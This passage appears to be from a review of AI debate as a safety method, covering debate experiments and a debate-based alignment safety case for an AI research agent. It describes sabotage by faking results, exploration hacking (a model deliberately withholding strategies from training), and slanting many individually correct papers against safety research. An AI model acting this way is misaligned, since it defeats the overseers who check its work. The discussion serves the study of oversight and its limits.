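A further experiment suggests that the judge was a bottleneck. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when Kenton and colleagues trained him on the known answers, but he improved only slowly when they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

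Another way to discourage false critiques is to check them. DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model, uses one model to list the faults in a proof and another to check whether those faults are real. Its developers began with proofs and critiques that human experts had graded. Debate would have to discourage false critiques on questions where such grades are unavailable or unreliable.

### Does training the opponent matter?

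The theorems assume that Bob gives his best reply, but experiments conflict on how much training him helps. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) approximated training by generating several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. On coding, puzzle and formal mathematics tasks, optimising both debaters worked no better than optimising only the proposer against a fixed critic. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues tried fixed critics in preliminary runs and did no better than with no critic. Selecting among responses can find only behaviour that the original model already produces fairly often, which may explain part of the difference.

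The results on longer debates are also mixed. More rounds protected the judge in the experiments that selected the best responses. Kenton and colleagues found that letting Alice reply to Bob helped a weakened judge but not the standard one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports no benefit from rebuttals in debates between untrained models.

A 2026 extension of the 2018 MNIST experiment gives a reason for caution about how debate helps. The judge, a small neural network, saw four of an image's 36 cells. In consultancy, one agent named what the image showed and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four. Both agents picked cells by searching for the best move, so the experiment examined optimal play without relying on training.

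When the judge was trained only on random cells, the consultant's answers became less accurate as it searched harder, by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly constant, but it never beat averaging the judge's verdicts over random choices of cells by more than 2.9 points. When the researchers trained the judge on the games, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, and both methods reached about 94 per cent accuracy on MNIST.

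In this setting the opponent mainly stopped the first agent from exploiting the judge's mistakes. That is useful, but it differs from the benefit in the complexity theorems, where an opponent lets a judge settle questions it otherwise couldn't. Recognising digits from a few cells may not be that kind of question.

### Four claims in a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows how a developer might combine the theorems with evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

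The argument has four main claims.

| Claim | What theory supports | What needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | A suitable pair of debaters exists | Training finds them, and the models do not hold back |
| At equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases | The debate theorems, if their assumptions hold | Human judgements are accurate, and the agent's arguments are stable |
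| The error rate stays low in use | Online learning limits the damage if the reward is accurate | Retraining is frequent enough |
| So few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Nothing in the debate theorems | Security measures and an analysis of possible attacks |

The greatest obstacle to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Reward curves would then flatten as they do at a real equilibrium. One proposed check is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward drops sharply, Bob had not been giving his best reply. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, both debaters seemed to stop improving, with no clear cycles. But the researchers tested each debater only against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, and those versions could all have missed the same strategy.

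The second claim needs more than a theorem because debate approximates a much longer process of human judgement, and that process could give wrong answers. In prover-estimator debate, Alice could still switch between meanings of an ambiguous term, the tactic that cross-examination was meant to stop. People may also make consistent errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. A low error rate on ordinary research would therefore be weak evidence of a low error rate on research by a trained agent.

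Sensitivity-based debate would make parts of this argument easier, because its guarantee holds for each question and Bob may need no training.

The fourth claim depends on more than the average error rate. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in each run, 1 per cent of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If the errors were independent, about one run in 25,000 would contain at least ten. But an agent that took ten bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same error rate. The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate does not rule out such clustering, so the developer would need separate evidence against it.

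The sketch itself concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work of this kind for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after developers have built it.

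### Correct answers with harmful choices

An agent could also do harm without making any errors that debate would count. Most research tasks have many acceptable answers. If a paper involves 20 decisions with two equally reasonable options each, there are about a million correct versions of it, and the agent chooses which one to write. An agent that wanted to discourage a certain line of safety research could always choose the option that makes the research look slightly less promising, and Bob would find no false statement to attack.

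The safety case sketch acknowledges that debates about whether a paper contains untrue claims may miss misleading framings and choices that are harmless individually but harmful together. Debating each of the agent's actions while it works would catch some of these. The sketch also relies on resetting the datacentre, so that the agent cannot build on what it did in earlier runs, and suggests looking for suspicious correlations between papers. But a reset does not remove a preference stored in the model, so every new copy could act on the same preference without communicating with the others.

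A developer would then have to decide whether many papers, each correct on its own, were slanted in the same direction. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine such correlated evidence.
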